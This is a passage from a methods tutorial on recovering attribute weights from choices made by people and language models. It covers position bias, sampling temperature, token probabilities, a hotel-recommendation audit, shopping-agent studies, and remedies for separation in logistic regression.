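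PRISM's designers had asked participants how important they found seven attributes, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues built a text measure for each attribute. For example, they measured factuality by the numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, and safety by counts of cautionary phrases. They then added five features the survey had not mentioned. Their regression used ratings instead of choices, but it compared answers to the same message, much as a choice model compares two flats.

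Length had the largest coefficient. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other features being equal. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusal and disclaimer language subtracted 2.14. Among the surveyed attributes, relevance to the message added 3.69 points, coherence 1.58 and cautionary phrases 0.05. Differences between the models and in the order of the answers explained 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6 per cent, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1 per cent.

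The count of cautionary phrases was almost unrelated to how safe people thought an answer was, so its weight is weak evidence of how much they care about safety. Similarly, how factual an answer seemed was related to its length but barely related to the measure of factuality. People may have preferred longer answers for their length alone or because they contained more information. The regression can't separate the two explanations, because nobody varied length while holding the content fixed.

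Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate weights for each participant, who had typically held six conversations. The weights estimated from one random half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with those from the other half. Their simulations showed that so few conversations would produce a correlation this low even if people's weights differed in stable ways.

### Finding the attributes automatically

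Researchers who work with text could instead take the attributes from an embedding model, which turns any text into a long list of numbers that a regression can use as predictors. But one person can't make enough choices to estimate a weight for every number, and the numbers have no names. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown over Penn State. An observer would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes, not to its earlier place in the alphabet, but in a regression both explanations would fit equally well.

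Their method uses a language model's sense of what counts as a reason. It has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Have a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. Have it group the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. For each dimension, have it judge which option in a pair scores higher, and turn these judgements into scores with a Bradley–Terry model.
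5. Find the direction in the embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers, that best matches the scores.

The researcher then estimates one weight per dimension. For films, the dimensions included emotional depth, action and humour.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. In the groups that made 20 choices and gave no other feedback, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the options vary most, is a stronger baseline than random directions. The named dimensions predicted choices better than the principal components did for dilemmas and about equally well for films, so using readable dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

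The method worked less well on chatbot answers, the domain closest to PRISM. The 15 dimensions captured 6 per cent of the variation between answers, compared with 15 to 17 per cent in the other domains, and they overlapped more. They did include conciseness and structure, which are close to the length and formatting that PRISM's survey left out. The method will still miss any feature that affects choices but that nobody would give as a reason, such as an option's place in the list. The scores also depend on the judgement of the language model that assigns them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not check the dimensions against an independent list. If the chooser is a language model, it would be wise to use a different one for the scoring.

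Other participants could correct the method's conclusions about their preferences as they went along. For dilemmas, corrections improved the predictions by 4.5 points when people could only accept or remove a conclusion and by 2.3 points when they could regrade it. For films, regrading improved the predictions by 2.6 points, but accepting or removing made no significant difference. People preferred the corrected profile to the uncorrected one in all four cases, including the one where corrections made no significant difference, so a chooser's approval of a set of weights is weak evidence that the weights are right.

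## Collecting choices from a language model

A language model's choice between two flats often depends on which is listed first, even though the order should not matter. The choice can also change with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation or an unannounced update to the model. Using a fixed procedure to ask the questions keeps most of these influences out of the estimated weights and shows how strong the others are.

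### The protocol

| Step | What goes wrong without it | How the failure shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each question in a fresh context | Earlier answers influence later ones | The previous answer helps to predict the next one |
| Force a choice | The model replies that both flats have merits | Many answers are missing, especially on close questions |
| Show each pair in both orders | A preference for the first flat or the letter A gets into the weights | The chosen flat changes when the flats swap places |
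| Use several paraphrases | The weights reflect one particular wording | Weights fitted separately for each wording differ |
| Log refusals and unreadable answers | The remaining answers are a biased selection | Failure rates differ between attribute levels or models |
| Fix the model version | The provider replaces the model halfway through | Questions repeated at the end get different answers |

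Yazan (2026) followed most of these steps in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*. The study asked four language models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. The 32 qualities make 496 pairs. Yazan gave each model every pair in both orders and under eight framings, always in a new context, and required a single capital letter as the answer. Refusals and unreadable replies were recorded as outcomes, but the models answered at least 99.99 per cent of the questions.

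Some services accept several questions in one call, which is cheaper. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether the extra questions affect the answers of Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to a call changed the average probability of an option by less than 0.0006. With a chat model, however, earlier answers are part of the input for the next one, so separate conversations are still safer.

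Refusals distort the estimates most when they depend on what the model would have answered. Suppose a model says "both are fine" whenever the flats' scores, including the noise, are less than 1 point apart. For the pair in which flat A leads by half a point, A's share of the remaining answers rises from 62 to 67 per cent, so the model looks more decisive than it is and the recovered weights are too large. A model can also refuse in only one direction. If it declines to answer whenever it would have rejected an applicant because of nationality, the data will not show that preference.

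The wording of a question can affect choices by drawing attention to some features of the options. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of asking "Which item would you select first?" instead of "Which item do you prefer?", which might strengthen a model's preference for names early in the alphabet. Yazan's eight framings varied both the wording and whether the update was for the model itself or for another assistant. Only 26 of 384 comparisons with the standard framing were significant after correction for multiple tests. But each score came from 31 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a 10-point shift.

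To guard against model updates, Rajput and colleagues requested a specific version of Jev on every call and set the run to stop if any other version replied. They also mixed the questions from all their experiments in random order, so when their account ran out of credit and the run stopped for about six hours, the gap did not separate one experimental condition from another. At the end they repeated 15,000 calls and found no drift.

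### Position effects and how to cancel them

If a model has no real preference between two flats but must choose one, it may choose based on their order. Suppose a chooser has weights of 4, 2 and 1 and no noise, and that it adds 1 point to whichever flat comes first. In the first section's pair, where flat B leads by half a point before the bonus, this chooser picks whichever flat comes first. A flat that leads by 2 points before the bonus wins in either position. Position therefore changes only the close decisions, which are often the most informative.

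Showing each pair in both orders stops the bonus from favouring either flat, but the regression still needs a position term. Suppose the noise is standard and the bonus is 2 points. A flat with a 1-point lead is chosen 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second. The average is 61 per cent, or log odds of 0.45. A researcher who pooled the two orders and left out the position term would estimate the lead at less than half its true size.

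If the attributes vary at random, a regression can estimate an average position effect even when each pair appears in one order. Only the swapped question shows which individual answers depended on the order. Yazan reports both an overall position bias, from 0 for none to 1 for a model that always takes the same slot, and the share of pairs in which the winner changed:

| Model | Position bias | Winner changes when the options swap |
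|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

Yazan counted a pair with conflicting answers as a tie. This keeps position from creating a false winner, but it pulls the scores of the last two models towards 50 per cent.

A simpler check is to count how often a model picks the first option across all questions. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models judge persuasion, 12 of 15 models did so between 45 and 58 per cent of the time. Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models picked the second option in 60 to 65.5 per cent of cases. Position can still affect a model's choices when the share is near 50 per cent, because the model may favour the first option in some questions and the second in others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used Jev to repeat political science studies, found an average position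 effect of 0.3 percentage points in one study, but swapping the options changed 8.5 per cent of winners. Random variation explains little of this, since repeating 493 identical questions changed the winner in 1.4 per cent of cases.

Position effects can also hide a preference completely. A model that always takes the first text will choose a given author's text exactly half the time when the orders are balanced. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which older models chose between texts written by people and by language models. Position decided the answer for 8 to 84 per cent of the items in a run, with a median of 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 took the first text 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another on the same task and day, so a correction estimated from one run may not be right for another.

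When a question has more than two options, swapping their order once is not enough to correct for position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the correct answer of a multiple-choice question through every position in turn, and a researcher can do the same with a flat. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' answers shifted further towards the top of the list as the number of options grew. Questions with two options avoid most of these problems.

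### Three kinds of answers and what noise means in each

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two letters, then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. It acts like the noise factor $\sigma$ in the random utility model, so halving it doubles every weight. Researchers who compare raw coefficients from two studies therefore need to know both temperatures.

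The score difference itself has two parts:

$$s_A - s_B = b_0 + \sum_i b_i d_i + u$$

The first part is the position term and weighted sum from the logit model. The second, $u$, is everything else about the question that affects the answer, such as the flats' names, the paraphrase, or a way of combining attributes that the weighted sum misses. Researchers can collect three kinds of data on this difference:

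| Data | What one question yields | What counts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 0 | A letter | $u$ |
| Repeated answers at a higher temperature | The share of A answers | $u$ and the random draw of each answer |
| Token probabilities | $s_A - s_B$ | $u$ |

At temperature 0, the model answers A whenever $s_A - s_B$ is positive. The answers are deterministic, but a logistic regression can still give modest coefficients because $u$ makes some answers differ from what the attributes predict. Small coefficients then mean that the attributes explain the answers poorly, not that the answers would vary if the questions were repeated. If the attributes explain every answer, the weights have no finite estimates, a problem the next section addresses. Repeating a question only checks that the service is deterministic. Treating ten copies of 50 answers as 500 independent answers would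 make the standard errors too small by a factor of about three.

At a higher temperature, repeating a question shows how close the decision is. If the model has a 62 per cent chance of choosing A, the share of A in ten answers estimates that chance with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and more answers reduce the error. But repeating a question does not average out $u$, so after a few repeats it is usually better to spend the money on new questions.

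Nucleus sampling, a common setting, can remove the randomness from a model's answers even at a fairly high temperature. It keeps only the most likely tokens, for instance the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent. With that cut-off and a temperature of 0.7, a model that would give one of two possible answers 83 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 gives that answer every time, if the software applies the temperature before the cut-off. A share of 100 per cent then shows only that the preference exceeds some threshold.

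Token probabilities give the strength of the preference directly. A single call can show that the model has a 62 per cent chance of answering "A", whereas estimating this as precisely by sampling would take thousands of answers. The researcher takes the difference between the log probabilities of "A" and "B" and fits an ordinary linear regression to it. This method gives finite weights even for a model whose sampled answers never vary. The researcher has to add up the probabilities of each letter's variants, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and check that the two letters together hold nearly all the probability. They won't if the model is likely to start its answer with words such as "I would choose".

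Many hosted models don't return these probabilities, and those that do may round them. Jev returns them in steps of 0.01, and in a pilot by Rajput and colleagues a third of them were exactly zero. Because the log of zero is undefined, the researchers added 0.005 to every probability before taking logs. Repeated calls to Jev also gave slightly different probabilities, which puts some random variation back into the data.

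Written reasoning causes a different problem. By the time a model has written a paragraph in favour of flat A, the letter A may have a probability of 99 per cent. The uncertainty was in which paragraph the model would write:

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

where $r$ runs over the possible pieces of reasoning. If 62 per cent of them end in A and the others in B, a single readout gives something close to 1 or close to 0, and never 0.62. The researcher has to sample the reasoning many times and average. Turning the reasoning off makes the readout usable again, but the weights then describe the model without reasoning.

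Probabilities also depend on the list of options. Rajput and colleagues added a third option to two-option questions and measured how much the log odds between the original two changed. The logit model predicts no change. The typical shift was 0.2 to 0.5 for Jev in the two main datasets, and 0.7 to 1.1 when they read token probabilities from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base. That model had no chat training, so the size of its shift may not apply to assistants, but comparing probabilities from lists of different lengths is still risky.

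### An audit of hotel recommendations

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, followed many of these steps in June 2026 when they asked twelve language models to recommend one of five invented hotels. The models ranged from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to open models small enough to run on a laptop. They randomized the levels of each hotel's seven attributes and its position in the list. All the hotels had four stars and a central location, and their names, such as Hotel Arden, came from a pool of 40 meant to be neutral.

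The main experiment had 3,024 choice sets per model. The request came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability, in one of nine wordings, giving 27 combinations of traveller and wording with 112 choice sets each. The model had to name the hotel before giving a short reason, so that the reason could not influence the choice. The temperature was 0.7.

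Baig and colleagues report AMCEs averaged over the twelve models. Picking at random from five hotels would give each a 20 per cent chance.

| Attribute | Change | Effect in percentage points | Equivalent in dollars a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 3.9 to 4.3 | +10.1 | 40 |
| | 3.9 to 4.7 | +31.6 | 126 |
| Price | $129 to $189 | −21.4 | – |
| | $129 to $249 | −30.0 | – |
| Eco-certification | none to Green Key | +11.6 | 46 |
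| Number of reviews | 45 to 2,100 | +8.3 | 33 |
| Latest review | 11 months to 3 days ago | +1.6 | 6 |
| Ownership | independent to chain | −1.8 | −7 |
| Management replies to reviews | no to yes | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Place in the list | first to fifth | −3.7 | – |
| | average of second to fifth, to first | +2.9 | 12 |

Rating and price had the largest effects. Whether the management replies to reviews made practically no difference, and the data are precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 1.5 points. All twelve models favoured higher ratings and lower prices, but the effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across models. Noise shrinks AMCEs, as the flat example showed, but it is unlikely to explain so wide a range.

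Hotels lost 21.4 points over the first $60 of added price but only 8.6 over the next $60. The dollar values ignore this difference and spread the 30-point loss evenly over $120. With the difference included, the advantage of first place is worth about $8 a night at the cheaper end of the range and about $20 at the more expensive end. The value of $126 for a top rating is slightly outside the range of prices shown to the models.

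Hardly any of the models had a position effect close to the 2.9-point average. Most showed almost no preference for either position, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. If the models count equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for more than two of the 2.9 points, and the other eleven average less than 1 point, or about $3 a night. At the average price effect, Gemini 2.0 Flash's advantage would be worth more than $100 a night. The $12 average is therefore of little use to a hotel owner who doesn't know which assistant a guest uses.

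Smaller experiments reused some of the choice sets and changed one thing at a time. One set the temperature to 0, one presented the hotels as web search results, one reversed the lines on each hotel's card to test whether the rating counted for more because it came near the top, and one asked for the reason before the choice. The search format moved the AMCEs by at most 1.3 points and the reason-first format by at most 0.8. No effect had a standard deviation above 1.5 points across the nine wordings. These figures are averages over the panel, so individual models may have moved further in opposite directions.

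The temperature test that Baig and colleagues take as a sign of stable weights is weaker than it looks. The ratio of the rating effect to the price effect was −1.07 at a temperature of 0.7 and −1.06 at 0. But when they put 108 choice sets to eleven of the models five times each at 0.7, eight of them, including all the Claude and Gemini models, gave the same answer every time. Lowering the temperature to 0 could hardly have changed those models' answers. The study's nucleus cut-off of 90 per cent may have contributed to this uniformity. Answers this uniform can also mean that the service is ignoring the temperature setting or returning stored replies, so both are worth checking.

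Two other checks failed. The hotel names slightly affected the choices (p < .001), but because the names were random, this should add to $u$ without biasing the weights. Baig and colleagues also planned to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its label by giving the hotels letters unrelated to their order, but this required token probabilities, and no model returned usable ones. Only 15 of 61,459 calls produced an unreadable answer, all when the small model Phi-3-mini had to rank three hotels. Two of the three researchers work for a travel company.

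### Shopping agents

Position mattered far more in an earlier study of shopping, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop in which language models chose from a page of products. They randomised the products' positions and badges and fitted a conditional logit model to each language model's choices. The logit model used the logarithm of price, so the value of a badge can be expressed as a percentage change in price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient was 1.06 for an "Overall Pick" badge and −1.62 for log price. A seller who gained the badge could therefore raise the price by a factor of $e^{1.06/1.62}$, or about 92 per cent, without the product being chosen less often.

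Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17 per cent increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Products sometimes did better in a later position than in the first. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row, but the gain was only half as large in the top left corner. A single term for "listed first" would have missed this pattern, so Allouah and colleagues estimated separate effects for rows and columns.

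Position still affected the models' choices when they read the same products as a plain text list, so the page's layout alone doesn't explain the effects. In the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first position most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effects, so researchers can't replace counterbalancing with an instruction.

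These models date from 2025, and results for newer ones are mixed. Most of the hotel panel was nearly neutral in 2026, including recent Claude models, yet Claude-Sonnet-5 changed its answer in almost half of Yazan's pairs. The questions may explain part of this difference, because the same bonus for first place changes many more answers when the options are close. Hotels differed in price and rating, which usually decided the choice, while Yazan's options were all desirable qualities with similar appeal.

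Reasoning, which Yazan had turned off, may also matter. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models at different levels of reasoning effort over 7,000 shopping sessions. A product's position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. Some models were also less likely to choose products in the middle of the list, and more reasoning effort reduced this tendency in all of them.

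### A model together with its instructions

Recovered weights depend on the prompt as well as the model, as Reusens and colleagues showed with business and student travellers. The shifts were smaller in the hotel audit, where eco-certification was worth $65 a night when the request came from the couple who cared about sustainability and $37 when it came from the family. First place in the list was worth $19 for the business traveller and $7 for the family. When Allouah and colleagues told shopping models to ignore position and prioritise price, price counted for much more and the "Overall Pick" badge for less.

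A model's choices can even depend on whom the question is about. Gemma4-31B chose "satisfaction with what it is" as the quality to improve in 8 per cent of comparisons when the update was for itself, and in 42 per cent when it was for another assistant. These questions are about different things, so neither figure is more truly the model's preference than the other. A researcher who wants to know how an assistant will treat customers should use the same instructions, persona and reasoning setting that the customers' assistant will have. To compare models, a researcher should give them identical prompts and repeat the comparison with several personas to see whether the models' ranking depends on the persona.

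Pooling several personas in one fit hides the differences between them, so it is better to fit each persona separately or add terms for the differences. The published result should state the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the dates of the calls. A model update can change the attribute weights even when everything else stays the same. Allouah and colleagues found that new versions of a model could drastically redistribute sales between the same products.

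## Fitting the regression and judging its precision

Standard software fits a logistic regression in well under a second, but the output looks just as tidy when the estimates are meaningless. Most of the work is preparing the data and checking the results.

### From answers to estimates

The regression needs one row per answer. Here are three rows for the flat chooser, with the first section's pair shown in both orders:

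| Question | Constant | Rent | Size | Quiet | Chose A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| First pair, swapped | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| New pair | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The three middle columns are the attribute differences, each divided by its range. The column of ones is for the position term. Swapping the flats reverses the sign of every difference but leaves the 1 unchanged, so the regression can distinguish a preference for the first flat from a preference for low rent. The regression should include the position term even when every pair appears in both orders, because leaving it out shrinks the other weights.

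The software then finds the weights that maximise the likelihood and calculates their standard errors from the Fisher information. The usual formula treats every answer as independent, so the standard errors are too small if the researcher asked each question ten times. Replacing the ten rows with one row that holds the share of A answers gives the same weights, but the standard errors are still too small if the software counts that row as ten independent trials.

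Clustered standard errors deal with this by treating the question as the unit of evidence. For each question $g$, the software adds up the errors of all the answers to it, and then uses the sums to calculate the variance of the weights:

$$s_g = \sum_{t \in g} (y_t - p_t)\, d_t, \qquad V = F^{-1}\Big(\sum_g s_g s_g^{\top}\Big)F^{-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if answer $t$ was A, $p_t$ is the fitted probability of A, $d_t$ is the row of predictors and $F$ is the total information. The standard errors grow when the ten errors all point the same way, because their sum is then large, and stay small when the errors cancel. All versions of a pair, including swapped and paraphrased ones, should go in the same cluster. In the hotel audit, Baig and colleagues clustered by choice set, because the five hotels in a set competed for one recommendation and all the language models saw the same sets. Another option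 is the bootstrap, which draws whole questions at random with replacement, refits the model each time and measures how much the weights vary.

A ratio of two weights needs its own confidence interval. Baig and colleagues used the Krinsky–Robb method, drawing 10,000 sets of coefficients from a normal distribution with the estimated means and covariances, calculating the ratio for each set and taking the middle 95 per cent of the results. They estimated that a top guest rating was worth $126 a night, with an interval from $122 to $131. Few studies have enough data for an interval that narrow. Suppose 400 choices by the flat chooser give estimated weights of exactly 4, 2 and 1. The ratio of rent to quiet is then 4, but its interval runs from roughly 2.5 to 10. The interval is lopsided because the weight on quiet, the divisor, could be fairly close to zero.

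### Choices that leave the weights without a finite estimate

Maximum likelihood fails altogether when the chooser is too consistent. Albert and Anderson (1984) showed that the outcome depends on which of three patterns the data follow. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, give the definitions, which for choices between flats amount to this:

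| Pattern | Meaning | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Any set of weights favours the rejected flat at least once | All finite |
| Complete separation | Some set of weights favours the chosen flat every time | Infinite |
| Quasi-complete separation | Some set of weights never favours the rejected flat but scores some pairs as ties | At least one infinite |

The third pattern occurs when a chooser always takes the cheaper flat but chooses inconsistently when the rents are equal. The weight on rent is then infinite, but the weights on size and quiet can be finite and depend only on the questions with equal rents.

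Software may not report the problem. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from a season that the Philadelphia 76ers had begun with 17 straight defeats. The program estimated the team's strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. The correct estimate is minus infinity, but the program's search stopped at −19.24. A standard test based on the reported estimate and standard error gives no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

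A linear programme can detect separation before the fit. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes one that searches for weights between −1 and 1 that never favour a rejected option. The data are separated if any such weights favour a chosen option at least once. The paper also shows that stronger preferences make separation more likely.

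Separation doesn't prove that the chooser is consistent. Candès and Sur cite Thomas Cover's result that, in large samples, choices made by coin toss are separated once the number of weights exceeds half the number of choices. If a coin decides 16 choices, Cover's counting formula still gives about a 6 per cent chance that some set of five weights predicts them all.

### What a consistent chooser reveals

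Suppose the flats in every pair differ on one attribute only, by the full range, and the chooser takes the better flat in all 50 questions. The likelihood is

$$L(b) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}\right)^{50}$$

The probability of 50 such answers in a row is 0.002 at a weight of 2, 0.40 at 4 and 0.98 at 8. A weight below about 2.8 would produce them less than 5 per cent of the time, so 2.8 is a reasonable lower limit. There is no upper limit, because the probability keeps rising towards 1 as the weight increases.

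A common remedy is to add a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before seeing the data. With a standard normal prior, which Plunkett and colleagues used, the most probable weight after $n$ such choices solves

$$\frac{n}{1+e^{b}} = b$$

The left side is the expected number of mistakes in $n$ questions for a chooser with weight $b$. The prior pulls the estimate towards zero and each extra answer pushes it up, so the estimate settles where the two balance. This happens at about 2.8 for 50 choices and about 4.7 for 500. The chooser is the same in both cases, and neither estimate measures how much the chooser cares about the attribute.

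After 500 choices without a mistake, the estimate of 4.7 conflicts with the data. A chooser with that weight would make nearly five mistakes on average, and the chance of making none is below 1 per cent. For a noisy chooser, by contrast, the effect of the prior shrinks as the number of choices grows. If the true weight is 4 and mistakes occur at the expected rate, the estimate is about 2.6 after 50 choices and 3.7 after 500, and it approaches 4 with further choices.

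With several attributes, separated data still say something about the ratios. Suppose a chooser with no noise weighs only rent and size, at 4 and 2. Offered a flat that is 200 cheaper but 30 square metres smaller, the chooser takes it:

$$0.5\,b_{\text{rent}} > 0.75\,b_{\text{size}}$$

When the saving is only 100, the chooser takes the larger flat:

$$0.25\,b_{\text{rent}} < 0.75\,b_{\text{size}}$$

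Rent must therefore count between 1.5 and 3 times as much as size. Both inequalities still hold after multiplying both weights by ten, so no number of such answers can determine how large the weights are. With 50 answers to each question, fitting with a standard normal prior gives weights of 3.9 for rent and 1.8 for size. With 500, it gives 14.3 and 7.1. The ratio changes little, from 2.15 to 2.03. It is close to the true value of 2 only by luck, because a chooser with a ratio of 2.9 would have given the same answers. Narrowing the range of possible ratios requires new questions with savings between 100 and 200.

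### Comparing the remedies

Removing the attribute whose weight is infinite typically discards the strongest predictor, as Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) warn in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. For someone who always takes the cheapest flat, this fix would remove rent.

The better remedies keep the attribute and change what the software maximises. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the log-likelihood. Subtracting $b^2/2$ for each weight gives the same estimate as the most probable value under a standard normal prior, so the two methods differ only in how they describe uncertainty. Firth's correction adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix:

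$$\tilde{\ell}(b) = \ell(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det F(b)$$

In the one-attribute example, this has the same effect as adding half a choice of the better flat and half a choice of the worse one, which gives $b = \ln(2n+1)$. Gelman and colleagues recommend a Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution and so allows an occasional large weight. The methods give quite different results for the chooser who never makes a mistake:

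| Method | 50 choices | 500 choices | 5,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Standard normal prior, or the matching ridge penalty | 2.8 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Firth's correction | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 (most probable value) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Lower limit from the choices alone | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.4 |

All of them keep the direction of the preference, and none can supply its size.

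Firth's correction has the advantage of not depending on units. Kosmidis and Firth prove that its estimates are always finite as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others, and that it pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50 per cent. Its intervals can still be misleading. After 50 perfect choices, the usual 95 per cent interval ends at about 7.4. A chooser with a true weight of 10 would nearly always make those 50 choices, so the interval would nearly always exclude the true weight.

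The effect of a ridge penalty or a normal prior depends on the attributes' units. Under a standard normal prior on the weight for the full range of rents, the flat chooser's weight of 4 is extremely unlikely. If the researcher measures rent in hundreds, the same preference becomes a weight of 1, which is ordinary under that prior. Dividing every attribute by its range puts the attributes on a common scale, but the penalty can still shift the ratios between weights because it has most effect on the weights that the data determine least. Gelman and colleagues rescale the predictors first and base their prior on the assumption that one attribute rarely changes the log odds by more than 5, which is enough to move a probability from 1 to 50 per cent.

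A full Bayesian fit gives a distribution for each weight and makes it easy to compute intervals for ratios and include outside knowledge, such as that people dislike high prices. The prior's shape then matters more. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, prove that under independent Cauchy priors a weight has no finite average if its attribute separates the data on its own, as price does when a chooser always takes the cheaper flat. The most probable value still exists, but software that reports averages will print a number that depends on the simulation run. Ghosh and colleagues found that normal priors gave weights of more reasonable size with separated data and predicted about as well.

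If the size of the weights matters, collecting better data helps more than changing the penalty. The researcher can get better data by reading token probabilities or sampling at a higher temperature. Otherwise it is best to report the ratios of the weights and the predicted choices, and to use the same number of questions for every chooser in a comparison.

### Too many weights for the number of choices

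Maximum likelihood can also exaggerate weights when the data are not separated, though separation is the extreme case. The more weights a regression has, the more easily it can fit chance answers as if they reflected preferences. This makes the chooser look more consistent than they are, and in a logit model, greater consistency means larger coefficients.

*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) shows that five or ten choices per weight, a common rule of thumb, are not enough. In simulations with 800 weights and 4,000 observations, or five per weight, the estimates were centred on 1.5 times the true values. Estimates of weights whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the textbook formula predicted 2.66. A test that should wrongly flag 5 per cent of such weights as significant flagged 10.8 per cent.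 With ten observations per weight, the estimates were still about 17 per cent too large.

These results come from a theory for large numbers of weights, so they are only a rough guide to a study with five weights and 50 choices. Studies with more weights are common, though. Nine attributes with four levels each, for example, need 27 coefficients.

The inflation scales every weight by roughly the same factor, so it largely cancels in ratios, although the extra scatter does not. The inflation still affects comparisons of raw coefficients between choosers. If two choosers are identical but one answered fewer questions, that one will tend to have larger estimated weights under maximum likelihood and smaller ones under a standard normal prior.

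Sur and Candès calculate the inflation factor from the number of weights per observation and the strength of the preferences. *SLOE* (2021), a faster method based on their theory, divides the estimates by that factor, which also narrows the confidence intervals. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that this doesn't work for separated data, because there is no finite estimate to divide. Firth's correction is a practical alternative. Kosmidis and Firth report that it performed about as well as Sur and Candès's method in experiments with many weights.

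### Fitting token probabilities

Token probabilities remove most of the sampling error. Suppose a language model follows the logit model exactly, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and no position preference. A single reading for each of three pairs used earlier gives the log odds of A:

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.5\,b_{\text{rent}} - 0.75\,b_{\text{size}} - b_{\text{quiet}} &= -0.5\\
0.25\,b_{\text{rent}} - 0.5\,b_{\text{size}} + 0.5\,b_{\text{quiet}} &= 0.5\\
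b_{\text{rent}} - b_{\text{size}} - b_{\text{quiet}} &= 1
\end{aligned}
$$

The only solution is weights of 4, 2 and 1. A fourth pair would also determine a position term. With sampled answers, the rent weight has a standard error of about 0.4 even after 400 choices.

A real model's log odds also include $u$, the effect of everything the weighted sum leaves out. If $u$ has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the attributes, and the levels vary uniformly, a linear regression on $n$ pairs estimates each weight with a standard error of about $\sqrt{6/n}$, which is 0.6 for 16 pairs and 0.12 for 400.

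A penalty can distort the weights more than the misfit does. Some researchers fit a logistic regression to the probabilities by entering each question twice, once as a choice of A with weight $P(A)$ and once as a choice of B with weight $1-P(A)$. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, with 16 decisions and a ridge penalty equivalent to a standard normal prior. On the three pairs above, the method recovers 4, 2 and 1 without a penalty, but gives 0.13, −0.11 and 0.02 with that one. The weight on size has the wrong sign even though the probabilities are exact, because the regression counts them as only three choices and the penalty overwhelms them. The distortion is smaller with 16 well-chosen pairs, but rescaling the weights afterwards can correct their overall scale, not their ratios.

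A researcher with token probabilities should therefore use little or no penalty, or fit the log odds directly by linear regression. The standard errors for the doubled rows are wrong because they include variation from random choices that were never made. Resampling the questions gives better standard errors.

### Pooling several choosers

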